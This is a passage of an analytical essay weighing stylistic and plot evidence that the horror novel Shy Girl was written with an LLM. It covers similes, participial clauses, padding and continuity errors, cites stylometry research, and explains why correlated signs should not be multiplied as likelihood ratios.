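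Comparison with other books is also necessary, and the choice of books matters. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues of top-selling self-published genre books on Amazon. They measured how much of each text consisted of rare expressions found in a few earlier books. The share was 41.6% in books where a detector had found substantial AI text, 37.2% in books where it had found none, and 19.1% in award-winning or nominated literature. Comparing only the AI-heavy books with the award-winning or nominated ones would have shown a gap of 22.5 points, but 18.1 of those points also separate the self-published books with no detected AI text from that literature.

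The study covers rare expressions, which are almost the opposite of stock phrases, and it depends on a detector to sort the books, so its numbers don't apply to "sharp". The same design could be used for the word, though. A useful comparison group for *Shy Girl* would be a few hundred self-published horror novels from before ChatGPT, preferably with first-person narrators.

The count should also cover every word, not just those already known as signs of AI writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that when researchers stopped an LLM from using the name Elara, it used Hemlock more. It also predicts, without a test, that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer". If that prediction is right, asking an LLM to avoid the well-known signs may produce different ones, and a book without the words "tapestry" or "shimmer" could still be machine-written.

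## Similes, groups of three and other sentence patterns

A writer can vary the words and still build every sentence the same way. According to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, an LLM's stock phrases may be templates, because the LLM can replace a word with a synonym or another form of it. *The Inner Life of an AI*, a book of ChatGPT prose examined in the paper, contains "I began to" more than fifty times. Counting favorite words, as people did with "sharp", would miss most of this repetition.

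Critics of *Shy Girl* have complained of at least eight sentence patterns:

- An adjective before almost every noun, as in "the sour stink of liquor".
- An action followed by a simile: "he enters like a storm".
- A list of three: "for looking, for praise, for command".
- "Not this but that", which rejects one description in order to offer another: "not who I was, but who I could become".
- "No X, no Y: just Z", which clears the scene before naming the one thing left in it. The widely quoted passages contain no exact example. The nearest is "nothing left but obedience, the quiet, and the hurt".
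- An em dash (the long dash) before an afterthought: "—but they always do".
- A melodramatic adjective: "the pathetic tremor of gratitude".
- A metaphor that makes no sense when pictured, such as a man's presence "turning the pastel air brittle".

The examples come from the novel's opening, which SHuSH reproduced, and from Goodreads' *Shy Girl Quotes*, where readers post lines they want to remember. The complaints about adjectives, similes and lists of three come from the Reddit post that Wall summarized, and Cavender pointed out the dash. The Courier's *'Shy Girl' by Mia Ballard* attributed the suspicion partly to an over-reliance on similes and metaphors. The New York Times, as quoted in Miller's Book Review, reported that readers found the metaphors "generic and confusing". A metaphor can be generic without being confusing, as when an angry man is compared to a storm.

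### The first two paragraphs

The two paragraphs in SHuSH contain eight sentences and 203 words. Gia, already partly a dog, describes her clothes and her bruises, and then her captor, smelling of liquor, comes in with a cake. Whyte took the start of the book rather than searching for its most suspicious lines. The sample may still be more ornate than the rest of the novel, because writers tend to work hardest on an opening.

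| Sentence | Words | Similes with "like" | Phrases that rename something | Abstract joined to concrete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The dress | 13 | none | "the kind that promises softness" | none |
| 2. Its tulle | 23 | "like a thousand tiny teeth" | "a cruel lover" | none |
| 3. The scratches | 23 | none | "a reminder of what I am"; "a pet, a thing" | none |
| 4. The hair bows | 26 | none | "a quiet violence made beautiful" | "quiet violence" |
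| 5. The socks | 31 | none | "a whisper of innocence"; "the ones he says shouldn't happen" | "whisper of innocence" |
| 6. The ache | 29 | none | "a second heartbeat"; "the kind of pain you get used to" | none |
| 7. His entrance | 30 | "like a storm" | none | his "presence" turns the air "brittle" |
| 8. The cake | 28 | "like plastic dipped in sugar"; "like something that belongs on a screen" | none | none |

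Renaming is the most common pattern here, although it isn't one of the eight complaints. Each of the first six sentences makes a statement and then adds at least one noun phrase that describes the same thing again, nine in all. "The bows on my pigtails pull too tight" is already complete, and "a quiet violence made beautiful" then adds how the reader should feel about it. The last two sentences also add to a finished statement, but in other ways. Without the additions, the eight sentences would shrink from 203 words to 50. The remaining text is plain and works rather well: white socks climb Gia's legs, the ache is low and rhythmic, the door bursts open.

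The passage has four similes in 203 words, or about 20 per thousand. At that rate, a 59,000-word novel would contain nearly 1,200, so the rate presumably falls later on. Only two of the four similes follow an action, and the passage has about a dozen actions, so the editor on Goodreads who wrote that a simile follows every action was exaggerating, at least about this page.

The similes also vary in quality. Tiny teeth are a good comparison for scratchy tulle, and the biting lover continues the image. "Like plastic dipped in sugar" is supposed to show that the frosting is too smooth, but a coat of sugar would make plastic rough. The cake is also described as "too perfect to hold", although he is holding it.

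The complaint about adjectives is the least accurate. Only eight of the passage's 47 nouns have a descriptive adjective directly in front of them. About 14 more adjectives come after the noun, as in "their frills delicate" and "something neat", which brings the total to about 22, or one word in nine. Readers had reason to find the prose heavy with adjectives, but they were wrong about where the adjectives appear.

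Only "for looking, for praise, for command" is a true list of three. It is slightly odd, since other people do the looking, and the writer may have bent the grammar to keep the rhythm. Far more often, the writer says things twice, in pairs such as "brittle and sharp", "low and rhythmic" and "steady and insistent", or longer ones such as "into something neat, into something pleasing".

The passage has one em dash and no examples of "not this but that" or "No X, no Y: just Z". Some phrases that look like strange metaphors are more literal than they seem. Gia has fur by this point, and the air is presumably "pastel" because Nathan keeps her in a room that chandlerks describes as bubblegum pink. Air that turns "brittle" is harder to picture, and the passage has already used that word for the dress.

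### Joining the abstract to the concrete

Calling frills "a whisper of innocence" sounds striking but gives the reader little to picture, because neither a whisper nor innocence is visible. The blogger nostalgebraist called phrases like this "eyeball kicks" in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about fiction by DeepSeek's LLM R1 and an experimental OpenAI model built for fiction. The term comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg and means flashy phrases that grab the reader at once. Scott Alexander's post about the essay, *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* on Astral Codex Ten, gives several examples, including one in which a jar of somebody's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber.

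nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, noticed the same habits in several LLMs. One was to join something abstract to something concrete or sensory. Another was to draw on a small stock of images, including shadows, echoes, whispers, voids, heartbeats, pulses, rivers and flowers. The opening of *Shy Girl* uses two of those eight, the whisper and the heartbeat, in consecutive sentences.

Other lines in the novel are built the same way. In one that Goodreads users posted, a "tremor of gratitude" "blooms like rot", which likens a single feeling to a shaking body, a flower and something decaying within seven words. "His amusement curled like smoke" compares a mood to smoke. The editor on Goodreads reported reading that exact phrase in other books by ChatGPT. The review doesn't name those books. The repeated phrase would be good evidence if it did and somebody had confirmed who wrote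 them.

Alexander blames the same preference training that may give LLMs their favorite words. Its raters have little literary training and may spend only a moment on each answer. Alexander's own parody, in which a woman's lips are "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary for about half a second, until the reader notices it means nothing. An LLM can easily produce such phrases by learning 20 or 30 impressive words and a rule for attaching concrete things to abstract ones. Alexander explains em dashes and "It's not X, it's Y" similarly, as techniques that work well in moderation and take little skill to copy.

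This argument is not based on an experiment. R1 dates from early 2025, almost certainly too late to have written *Shy Girl*, so the comparison is useful only if LLMs available in 2024 had the same tendency. The technique is also much older than any LLM. Emily Dickinson called hope "the thing with feathers", and Ginsberg used the phrase "hydrogen jukebox" in "Howl", published in 1956.

Alexander's explanation also fits some human writers. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Kenyan essayist who says that ChatGPT writes like people who went through Kenya's primary schools. Pupils there prepared for a forty-minute composition exam by memorizing lists of "wow words", and learned to write that someone "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Alexander adds that both the pupils and the examiners had limited English, so anything that sounded clever on a quick reading earned good marks.

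Ballard's readers rewarded her in a similar way. One Goodreads reviewer called the writing "lush", said they could tell Ballard was a poet, and highlighted many sentences. A self-published novelist whose readers share quotations has good reason to write lines that impress on their own, even if they don't make sense together.

### Studies of LLM grammar

Counting ordinary grammatical features is a fairer test of a suspected book than picking out striking phrases, which anyone can find, because few readers notice such features and the categories existed before the accusation. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six LLMs about 500 words of each human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts were of six kinds, including fiction, blogs and academic writing. The researchers then compared the LLMs' continuations with what the human author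 had written next. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

For each passage, they measured 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The table shows four features that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used much more than people did, and how many times each occurs in the opening of *Shy Girl*.

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans | Effect size (d) | Uses in the opening |
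| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present participial clause | 5.3 times | 1.38 | 3 |
| "That" clause as subject | 2.6 times | 0.77 | 3 |
| Nominalization | 2.1 times | 1.23 | 1 |
| Phrasal coordination | 1.9 times | 0.81 | 3 |

A present participial clause is an "-ing" clause attached to a main statement. For example, GPT-4o wrote that a wrestler "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". The opening of Shy Girl has three of these clauses. In one, Gia's tulle is sharp, "brushing against my fur", and the other two begin with "yanking" and "dragging". The "that" clauses in Biber's list are relative clauses, such as "a cruel lover that bites". Phrasal coordination joins two words of the same kind with "and", as in "low and rhythmic".

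A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or adjective. Biber's method counts words with endings such as "-tion" and "-ness", which here gives only "softness". Including "innocence", "violence" and "presence" would bring the count to four.

The effect size, d, is normally the average difference between an LLM passage and its human counterpart, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.38 means GPT-4o had the higher rate in about 92% of pairs. For phrasal coordination, the figure is 79%.

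This study is more relevant to *Shy Girl* than most research on LLM fiction, because GPT-4o was available when someone could have used it on the novel. It also partly supports Alexander's explanation. As with favorite words, the habit seems to come from later training. Before that training, Meta's Llama 3 used these features about as often as people did, and afterward it used them far more often. But Alexander also blames the limited ability of small models, and Reinhart and colleagues found that larger models had much the same habits as smaller ones.

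How strongly three participial clauses in 203 words suggest AI writing depends on how often human novelists use such clauses. Suppose they use three per thousand words, which is a guess, and GPT-4o uses 5.3 times as many. A passage of this length would then contain 0.6 on average if a person wrote it and 3.2 if GPT-4o did. If the clauses fall at random, finding exactly three is about 11 times as likely in the GPT-4o passage. But if lyrical novelists use six per thousand and GPT-4o's rate is unchanged, it is only about 2.5 times as likely. Differences between individual novelists would lower that ratio further, since some use these clauses constantly.

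The rate in human fiction therefore matters a great deal, but the ratio of 5.3 combines all six kinds of writing. People use participial clauses often in stories and rarely in conversation, so the ratio for fiction alone may well be smaller. However, Reinhart writes in *llm style*, a set of notes on the subject, that the LLMs kept a dense, rather academic style even when the prompt was fiction or a television script.

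*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that LLM texts had more present participles and nominalizations than either student reports written before LLMs or expert writing. This makes it less likely that frequent use of these forms merely reflects skill or inexperience. But statistics reports are very different from horror fiction, and their writers weren't trying to sound poetic.

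### Adjectives, similes and bodies

Research on adjectives gives the critics some support. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 33% more adjectives in LLM essays than in human essays. When researchers asked LLMs to edit human essays minimally, adjectives still rose by 40% to 87%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Heavy use of adjectives is therefore a sign that an LLM drafted or edited a text, but it doesn't show which.

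The position of the adjectives fits ChatGPT's style less well. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) describes that style as full of nouns, nominalizations and adjectives placed before nouns, but most adjectives in the opening of *Shy Girl* come after the noun. The essay study also found that minimal LLM edits removed 31% to 56% of pronouns, whereas this passage uses "I", "me" or "my" eight times. The pronoun count means little, because a first-person narrator describing her own body can hardly avoid these words.

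In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), two people counted similes, metaphors, antitheses and exaggerations in Persian literary texts by humans and six LLMs. GPT-4.1 used the most figures of speech and put a simile in all 100 of its texts. The human texts had a more balanced mixture, though similes and metaphors were also their main devices. GPT-4.1 came out after *Shy Girl*, and its habits in Persian may not match those of older models in English, but the study shows that an LLM asked for literary writing can produce similes reliably.

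The most relevant work on fiction in English looks at what the figures of speech describe. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which mentions *Shy Girl* in its introduction, took 10,272 short stories by human authors and had five LLMs write a story from the premise of each. An LLM then answered 304 questions about every story, and its answers agreed well with people's on a sample.

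The LLM stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the human stories. Imagery of smell appeared in 82% of the LLM stories and 57% of the human ones. A human author might write that a character felt afraid, while an LLM would describe a tight chest and cold sweat. The opening of *Shy Girl* also conveys emotion this way. It describes the ache as a heartbeat, the man brings a "sour stink", and Gia never names a feeling.

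Those percentages give likelihood ratios of about 2.1 for bodily emotion and 1.4 for smell. Both are small, and they would probably be smaller for a novel about a woman turning into a dog, because body horror depends on physical sensation and smell matters to dogs. The human stories in the study came from published anthologies, which makes them a poor comparison for self-published horror. The LLMs in the study were also all newer than the book.

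### Overwriting without an LLM

Ballard calls the style lyrical and feverish. Several people disliked it for faults that human writers also have. One Goodreads reviewer, who had read the self-published edition, called it "the very definition of purple prose" and wished they had counted the similes beginning with "like". Another complained in March 2025 of the same similes on nearly every page. In *Editor weighs in on ShyGirl*, a thread on a writers' forum, Pamela Jo thought many of the supposed AI samples looked like "just really bad writing". Publishers Weekly praised the "vivid, visceral descriptions" in its otherwise unfavorable review.

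A human writer who overwrites could produce every pattern that the critics named. The em dash is the weakest evidence. Dickinson used dashes constantly, and copyeditors add and remove them. Readers also change them when quoting. Two people posted the same passage to Goodreads, one with an em dash and the other with a hyphen.

LLMs' punctuation has also changed. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. In *How to Identify AI-Written Web Fiction*, recordcrash found that newer LLMs use semicolons or commas where earlier ones used dashes, and that people had already begun replacing the dashes by hand. If dashes, semicolons and commas can all be suspicious, punctuation is of little use in telling AI writing from human writing.

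Lists of three are nearly as weak a sign of AI writing. Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people" has the same structure as "for looking, for praise, for command". recordcrash includes lists of three among the habits of LLM fiction, but doesn't say how often either LLMs or people use them.

The novel's strongest example of groups of three is in the author's note, which isn't in Gia's voice, so her OCD and captivity can't explain it. Four sentences that a Goodreads reviewer copied from the note contain three lists of three in only 41 words, including "to endure, to adapt, to rise above". Either Ballard habitually writes in threes, or an LLM wrote or reworded the note as well. Anything Ballard wrote before ChatGPT came out could also help show which explanation is right here.

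Readers have posted 19 passages from the novel on Goodreads, two of them duplicates. Five of the other 17 use the "not this but that" pattern, rejecting one description and then supplying another. That is a high proportion, but the readers were choosing memorable lines. The pattern is an easy way to make a line memorable, which is also why politicians like it.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs overuse the formula. nostalgebraist and Coagulopath found it in R1's fiction, and recordcrash considers it universal among current models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations in scientific text after an LLM had paraphrased it, though a negation can be any sentence with "not" in it. None of these sources shows how much more common the formula is in AI-written novels than in human-written ones.

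Checking whether a reader would have believed the rejected half might be a better test than counting. Gia says that "it's not the punishments that hurt the most" but the absence of everything else. A reader would expect the punishments to hurt most, so the sentence corrects a reasonable belief. "Time here doesn't have edges; it drips and folds" rejects something that nobody believed. Many examples like the second would suggest that the writer was following a formula. Human writers do this too, but probably less often when they are thinking about the scene.

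Similes and abstract-concrete phrases are stronger evidence of AI writing in combination with particular images than alone. Any overwriter may use too many similes, and poets have always described abstract things as physical. A whisper and a heartbeat are somewhat stronger evidence, because both are on a known list of LLM clichés. But critics compiled that list from phrases that annoyed them in LLM fiction, without checking how often the same images appear in amateur poetry. LLMs may use these images because they were already clichés in amateur writing.

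Of these patterns, participial clauses are the strongest evidence of AI writing. Reinhart and colleagues found that an LLM from the right period used them far more often than people do, and the novel's critics weren't looking for them, so they didn't choose passages that were full of them. But an inexperienced novelist could plausibly have written them without AI. Writing guides have long warned beginners against too many "-ing" clauses, which suggests that inexperienced novelists overuse them. Settling the question would require a comparison with older self-published novels, as it would for "sharp".

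The repeated renaming phrases may be just as informative, since they appear in six consecutive sentences of the opening. But Biber's list has no category for them, so Reinhart's results don't show whether LLMs use them more than people do. Human writers also learn to use them. In the 1960s the American teacher Francis Christensen popularized the "cumulative sentence", a short statement followed by descriptive phrases, and writing courses still teach it.

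recordcrash argues that even bad human writers stop using a pattern for a while once they notice it, whereas an LLM keeps repeating it. The opening of *Shy Girl* has a short first sentence followed by seven of 23 to 31 words, each of which adds description to a statement that was already complete. Elsewhere, though, the novel uses fragments, such as "A pet. A prisoner." Counting sentence lengths and added phrases in each chapter would show whether the prose ever changes pace for long. The argument also assumes that human writers notice their patterns, which many don't.

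Like the many uses of "sharp", these patterns aren't independent evidence, so their likelihood ratios shouldn't be multiplied together. In the opening, nearly all the similes, participial clauses and renaming phrases come from the single habit of adding something after the main statement.

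## Gaps in logic, padding and clean spelling

Critics of *Shy Girl* also say the story doesn't hold together. The New York Times listed "gaps in logic" among the patterns it considered typical of AI writing. The most detailed examples come from *Dog Eat Dog*, an essay by the novelist and former ghostwriter chandlerks, and from Goodreads reviews.

### Where the story stops adding up

Gia's OCD is prominent in the first 95 pages and then almost disappears. The reader chandlerks remembers no new rituals or obsessions after Nathan cages her. A Goodreads reviewer thought the disorder was stereotyped from the start, since Gia lines up her shoes and counts her chews without seeming distressed. The OCD may not vanish so abruptly, though, because another Goodreads reader, in June 2025, praised a scene in which Gia realizes that being treated like a dog is unhygienic.

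Gia tells her friend Kennedy that she has listed the risks of finding a sugar daddy and worked out how to reduce them. She then goes to Nathan without giving anyone his address. The list has no effect on anything she does, though Kennedy believes her and nobody suggests that she made it up.

Gia narrates in the first person and the present tense, so her prose could change as she turns into a dog, but it stays the same. During the transformation she still laughs "quietly, bitterly, at the absurdity of it". chandlerks would have preferred something like *Flowers for Algernon*, Daniel Keyes's story in which the narrator's spelling and grammar decline with his mind.

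The least convincing example is the section heading "Year One", which comes about ten pages before Gia learns that Nathan means to keps her beyond the agreed eight hours. The heading isn't part of Gia's narration, and letting readers know about a danger before the heroine does is an old way to create dread. It worked on chandlerks, who says the placement could be called a mistake but enjoyed the sudden change of scale, and on a Goodreads reviewer who wrote that the heading "hit hard".

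A smaller fault is that the book describes the cage as latching shut and mentions a lock only later, so one Goodreads reviewer spent a long time wondering why Gia didn't just open it.

Few of these faults are strict contradictions. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that must be false if everything else in the story is true, given what readers know about the world. A cage can have both a latch and a lock, and a woman can write a list and ignore it, or lie to her friend, so these details don't meet that definition. chandlerks calls part of the OCD problem "a missed opportunity" rather than a plot hole. Most of the faults are things the novel sets up and then doesn't use.

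### Writing a novel in pieces

An LLM without the text of earlier chapters can drop parts of the story as well as repeat phrases. Suppose somebody asks it for chapter 12 and pastes in a summary of the first eleven. If the summary says that Nathan keeps Gia in a cage but leaves out her OCD, nothing in the prompt would lead the LLM to write about her rituals. It may also add a lock, because cages often have one.

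LLM summaries lose details that matter. In one fairy tale that Ahuja and colleagues used, a dragon is in a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while asleep.

Anyone using an LLM to write *Shy Girl* would have needed several requests. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 2,000 prompts that each asked for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words, so a novel of about 59,000 words would take 48 answers. The reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 9,050 words and would need seven.

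GPT-5's stories also had fewer contradictions than GPT-4o's. An automatic checker found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories and 0.71 in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's most common errors were in timelines and plot logic, a category that includes abandoned plot elements. These figures cover errors within a single answer, and a book assembled from 48 answers could also have contradictions between one answer and another.

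In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of the story helps. Their software has an LLM write scene by scene, keeps notes on events, characters and unresolved threads, and checks each new scene against the notes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model from 2026, turning off the notes raised the error rate from 0.13 to 0.75 per 10,000 words. Each condition had only 20 stories, so this is a difference between one error and about ten.

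Without this software, the three 2026 models in the study made between 0.08 and 0.66 errors per 10,000 words when asked for at least 12,000 words. Models still make these errors, but the rate depends heavily on the model, and stronger ones have come out since. Current models can also take in a whole novel at once. GPT-4o could nearly always have taken in a novel of this length too, but ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions allowed only about a quarter of its full capacity. Gaps in logic are therefore better evidence of AI writing in a book finished by early 2025 than in one written now. A new novel full of contradictions might even be more likely to have been written by a human.

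### Human plot holes

Human authors make the same mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues mention that Arthur Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

They also used an LLM to check human stories and LLM versions of them for continuity errors. It flagged 14% of the classic short tales and between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which LLM wrote them. Among longer fairy tales, it flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the LLM summaries. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were available early enough to have been used on *Shy Girl*. The checker was right only 74% of the time in a test on short stories, so some of its flags were wrong.

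The ratio can't be applied directly to a novel. The retellings and summaries were only about 1,000 words long, and a book nearly 60 times that length will probably contain a continuity error whether a person or an AI wrote it. The number of errors might still be informative, but nobody seems to have counted them in *Shy Girl* or in similar self-published horror. Classic fairy tales also make human writing look more consistent than it usually is, because storytellers and editors had plenty of time to correct them.

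A count of a book's errors would depend on who was looking. Two professional web novelists, paid by Li, Guo and colleagues to find errors planted in 200 stories, found 171 of 1,000. If professionals looking for errors miss five out of six, a novelist without an editor will miss plenty in their own book. A reader who already suspects AI may also find faults that an admirer would overlook.

There is some evidence that Ballard's plots have gaps in logic with or without AI. A Goodreads reviewer wrote that at some point in *Sugar*, Ballard's first novel, "everything just stopped making sense", and thought *Shy Girl* had the same fault, but worse. If a person wrote *Sugar*, AI isn't needed to explain the weak plotting of *Shy Girl*.

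### Padding

chandlerks suspects an LLM mainly because of the padding. When Gia first sees the dog cage, she asks Nathan whether he has a dog, and a passage follows before the answer. It adds nothing new. According to chandlerks, the book does this constantly, between lines of dialogue and between the steps of an action. The essay calls this quality "compressibility", meaning that a reader could shorten the prose a great deal and lose very little. The novel's opening fits the description, since it shrinks from 203 words to 50 without its added descriptions.

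An LLM might pad a scene because the prompt contains too little plot to fill it. If somebody supplies 100 words of plot and asks for a 1,000-word scene, the program has to generate the other 900. New events might conflict with the plot, so the most likely additions are reactions, sensations and silences. A novel assembled from dozens of such scenes would have a lot of prose around each event. chandlerks thinks the only vivid character is Turtle, the homeless man Gia loves, and guesses that Ballard gave the program concrete details about him but not about the others.

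But a person might pad that scene too. Readers have probably guessed what the cage is for, and making them wait for Nathan's answer is a reasonable way to build suspense, so the padding may be a poor attempt at that.

Readers also disagreed about the length. One Goodreads reviewer would have cut the captivity by half, while another wanted a longer book because each year gets only a couple of scenes. Both complaints make sense if the novel describes too few events at too much length. A third reviewer found the chapters "tight, urgent, and attention-grabbing".

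Padding is hard to measure. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) defines density as the amount of substantive content relative to length, and measures it automatically using entropy (roughly how hard each word is to predict) and idea density (the number of statements per word). Both could miss the padding in *Shy Girl*. Strange metaphors are hard to predict, so they raise entropy, and idea density normally counts an adjective as a statement, so "a quiet violence made beautiful" scores well. A better test would be to cut the suspected padding from a few chapters and see whether people who read the short version understand later chapters as well as people who read the full one. Even if they did, that would show only that the book is padded, not that AI wrote it.

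### A human plot with machine prose

The padding leads chandlerks to conclude that an LLM wrote most of the prose, but that Ballard probably devised the plot and characters. The essay praises the plot for escalating steadily and never getting stuck. It also argues that an LLM would have been unlikely to choose the plot's oddest features. Gia's transformation has no clear cause, and her captivity lasts seven years, whereas thrillers usually take place over a short period.

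chandlerks has very little confidence in this theory and describes it as wild speculation. The essay offers no proof and questions whether proof is possible. Without the public accusations, chandlerks might not have separated the plot from the prose at all, and adds: "I'm not doing it with confidence now!" The essay also allows that Ballard may have used no AI, used it for everything, or used it in some way that nobody has guessed.

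The essayist, chandlerks, ghostwrote two young-adult novels from plots that a company's staff had put together in meetings. That is good practice at recognizing a book whose plot and prose come from different sources, but it may also lead chandlerks to see that split in books that don't have it.

The plot may be less original than it would have to be for the theory to hold. Publishers Weekly called it "a simplified blend" of earlier work, and chandlerks had already seen *Good Boy*, a 2022 Norwegian thriller with a similar premise. An LLM could also have written an outline after somebody suggested the transformation.

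Russell and colleagues compared human and LLM stories and found that 79% of the LLM stories had no subplots, against 57% of the human ones. The LLM plots were also more linear and had fewer loose ends. *Shy Girl* resembles the LLM stories in having a single track, since chandlerks describes it as "one big arc". But other features are more typical of the human stories. The book opens with a scene from late in the story, Kennedy and Gia's parents never return to affect the plot, and a reviewer on the reading app Reado complained that it leaves many loose ends.

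Loose ends can be evidence for or against AI writing. A short story that an LLM plans in one go tends to tie everything up, while a novel that it writes in 48 pieces may leave the stories of some of the characters unfinished. The Times's "gaps in logic" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how somebody might have used the program.

Russell and colleagues' classifier could test the theory more thoroughly. It can classify a story by plot, character and other narrative choices while ignoring style. When the researchers had an LLM rewrite 278 LLM stories to remove clichés and purple prose, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 out of 100. If a novel has a human plot and machine prose, this classifier should label it human, while one that examines style should label it machine-written. However, the researchers trained it on stories of about 5,000 words, so it might not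 work on a novel.

The violence is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT wrote the scenes. In tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, safety filters stopped GPT-4o from completing 226 of the 2,000 stories. *Shy Girl* contains rape, torture and a scene in which Gia eats her stillborn offspring, which should have caused more refusals than an average story. Careful wording or a less restricted LLM could have avoided these refusals. A Goodreads reviewer who likes extreme horror also found nothing in the book "super graphic", so the prose may be milder than the plot suggests.

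### Nonsense with correct spelling

According to Jezebel, the frankie's shelf video argues that the novel is full of conceptual errors and flowery nonsense but has almost no mistakes in spelling or grammar, a combination it describes as "non-human". The reasoning is that a careless person would be careless about spelling and grammar too, whereas an LLM spells almost perfectly even when it writes nonsense.

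Many readers, however, complained of typos and odd formatting. Most of them had the self-published edition:

| Reader | Copy | Faults reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goodreads, May to July 2025 (three reviews) | Self-published, since no other edition was out | Bad formatting in all three, typos in one |
| Goodreads, edited March 2026 | Self-published paperback with a "Galaxy Press" logo | Typos, paragraphs broken mid-sentence, pages ending halfway down |
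| Goodreads, September 2025 | Advance copy of the self-published edition | Significant formatting faults in the released version |
| Goodreads, January 2026 | Self-published, read about a year earlier | Some typos and formatting faults |
| chandlerks | Self-published paperback | Formatting errors throughout |
| Reado, undated | Probably self-published | Various formatting errors |
| Goodreads, edited March 2026 | Online copy, edition unknown | Noticed no formatting faults |
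| Goodreads, February 2026 | Advance copy of the re-release | Spelling and grammar errors |
| Frankie, as reported by Jezebel | Unknown | Almost no spelling or grammar mistakes |

The February 2026 reviewer mentions a story added for the re-release, but both Hachette editions added one, so the advance copy could have been of either. Publishers often send out advance copies before final proofreading, which would explain the remaining mistakes.

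Formatting faults are almost no evidence of authorship, because they usually appear when a manuscript is converted into a printed book or an e-book, which can go wrong with any text. Typos are more relevant, because LLMs seldom make them, but none of these reviewers quotes one, and some may have counted stray line breaks as typos.

Correct spelling is most useful as evidence of AI writing when nobody has proofread the book. The self-published edition comes closest to that, but readers reported typos in it. If Frankie read Wildfire's edition, a copyeditor had already corrected it. Copyeditors and spellcheckers fix spelling much more reliably than they fix a silly metaphor or a forgotten disorder, so a badly written human novel can be published with correct spelling and its other faults intact.

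Listing the typos could help show which passages an LLM wrote or reworded. An LLM that rewords a passage normally corrects its spelling too, so a surviving typo suggests that a person typed that passage, or at least changed it after any AI edit. Finding typos only in the plain sentences would support the idea that an LLM wrote or reworded the ornate ones. If the similes and descriptions of silence contain just as many typos, a person probably typed those as well.

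## How well such signs separate human from machine writing

Typos, similes and repeated words turn up both in novels by people and in novels by LLMs. How far one of them should change a reader's mind depends on how likely AI seemed beforehand, and on how much more common the sign is in AI text. The rule is

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the share of AI-written books with the sign, divided by the share of human-written books with it.

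All the numbers in this example are invented. An LLM wrote 100 of 1,000 self-published horror novels, so a novel picked at random has a 10% chance of being AI-written. Silences "stretch" in 74% of the AI novels and 26% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. The phrase therefore appears in 74 AI novels and 234 human ones. A novel that contains it has a 24% chance of being AI-written, more than double the original 10%, but about three in four accusations based on the phrase would be wrong.

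### Ten signs of one style

Critics of *Shy Girl* found many signs, but the ratios for those signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent. This means that a human novel with one of them is no more likely than other human novels to have the rest, and likewise for AI novels. The signs are not independent, because a human novel written in ornate prose is more likely than other human novels to have several of them. Multiplying the ratios for ten signs like the stretching silence would therefore overstate the evidence, giving a ratio of about 35,000 and turning a 10% chance of AI writing into near certainty.

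Suppose 80% of the AI novels are ornate and only 20% of the human ones are. An ornate novel has a 90% chance of containing any given sign and a plain one has a 10% chance, whoever wrote it, which gives the 74% figure for AI novels (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Almost any novel with several of the signs is ornate, and once a reader knows a novel is ornate, finding more signs gives no further evidence about whether a person or an AI wrote it.

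| Signs found | Ratio from multiplying | True ratio | Chance of AI, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 3 | 23 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 10 | 35,000 | 4.0 | 31% |

The last seven signs add almost no evidence. Ornate prose is four times as common among the AI novels, so the true ratio can't exceed 4.

Real signs aren't this strongly correlated. A sign adds evidence if it is more common in ornate AI prose than in ornate human prose. If it appeared in 90% of the ornate AI novels and 45% of the ornate human ones, it would double the odds and raise the 31% to 47%. A comparison with other overwritten horror would therefore be more useful than a longer list of signs. Signs with separate causes also help more than signs that come from the same habit. For example, a character called Elara and a fondness for similes are probably less closely related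 than similes and metaphors are.

### Readers who can tell

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for most of the signs in *Shy Girl*, but researchers have measured how often readers are right when they weigh all the signs together, which avoids the problem of multiplying ratios for separate signs. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each of 300 short nonfiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic, and LLMs wrote the other half from the same headlines. The readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, giving a verdict, a confidence score and a paragraph of explanation for each.

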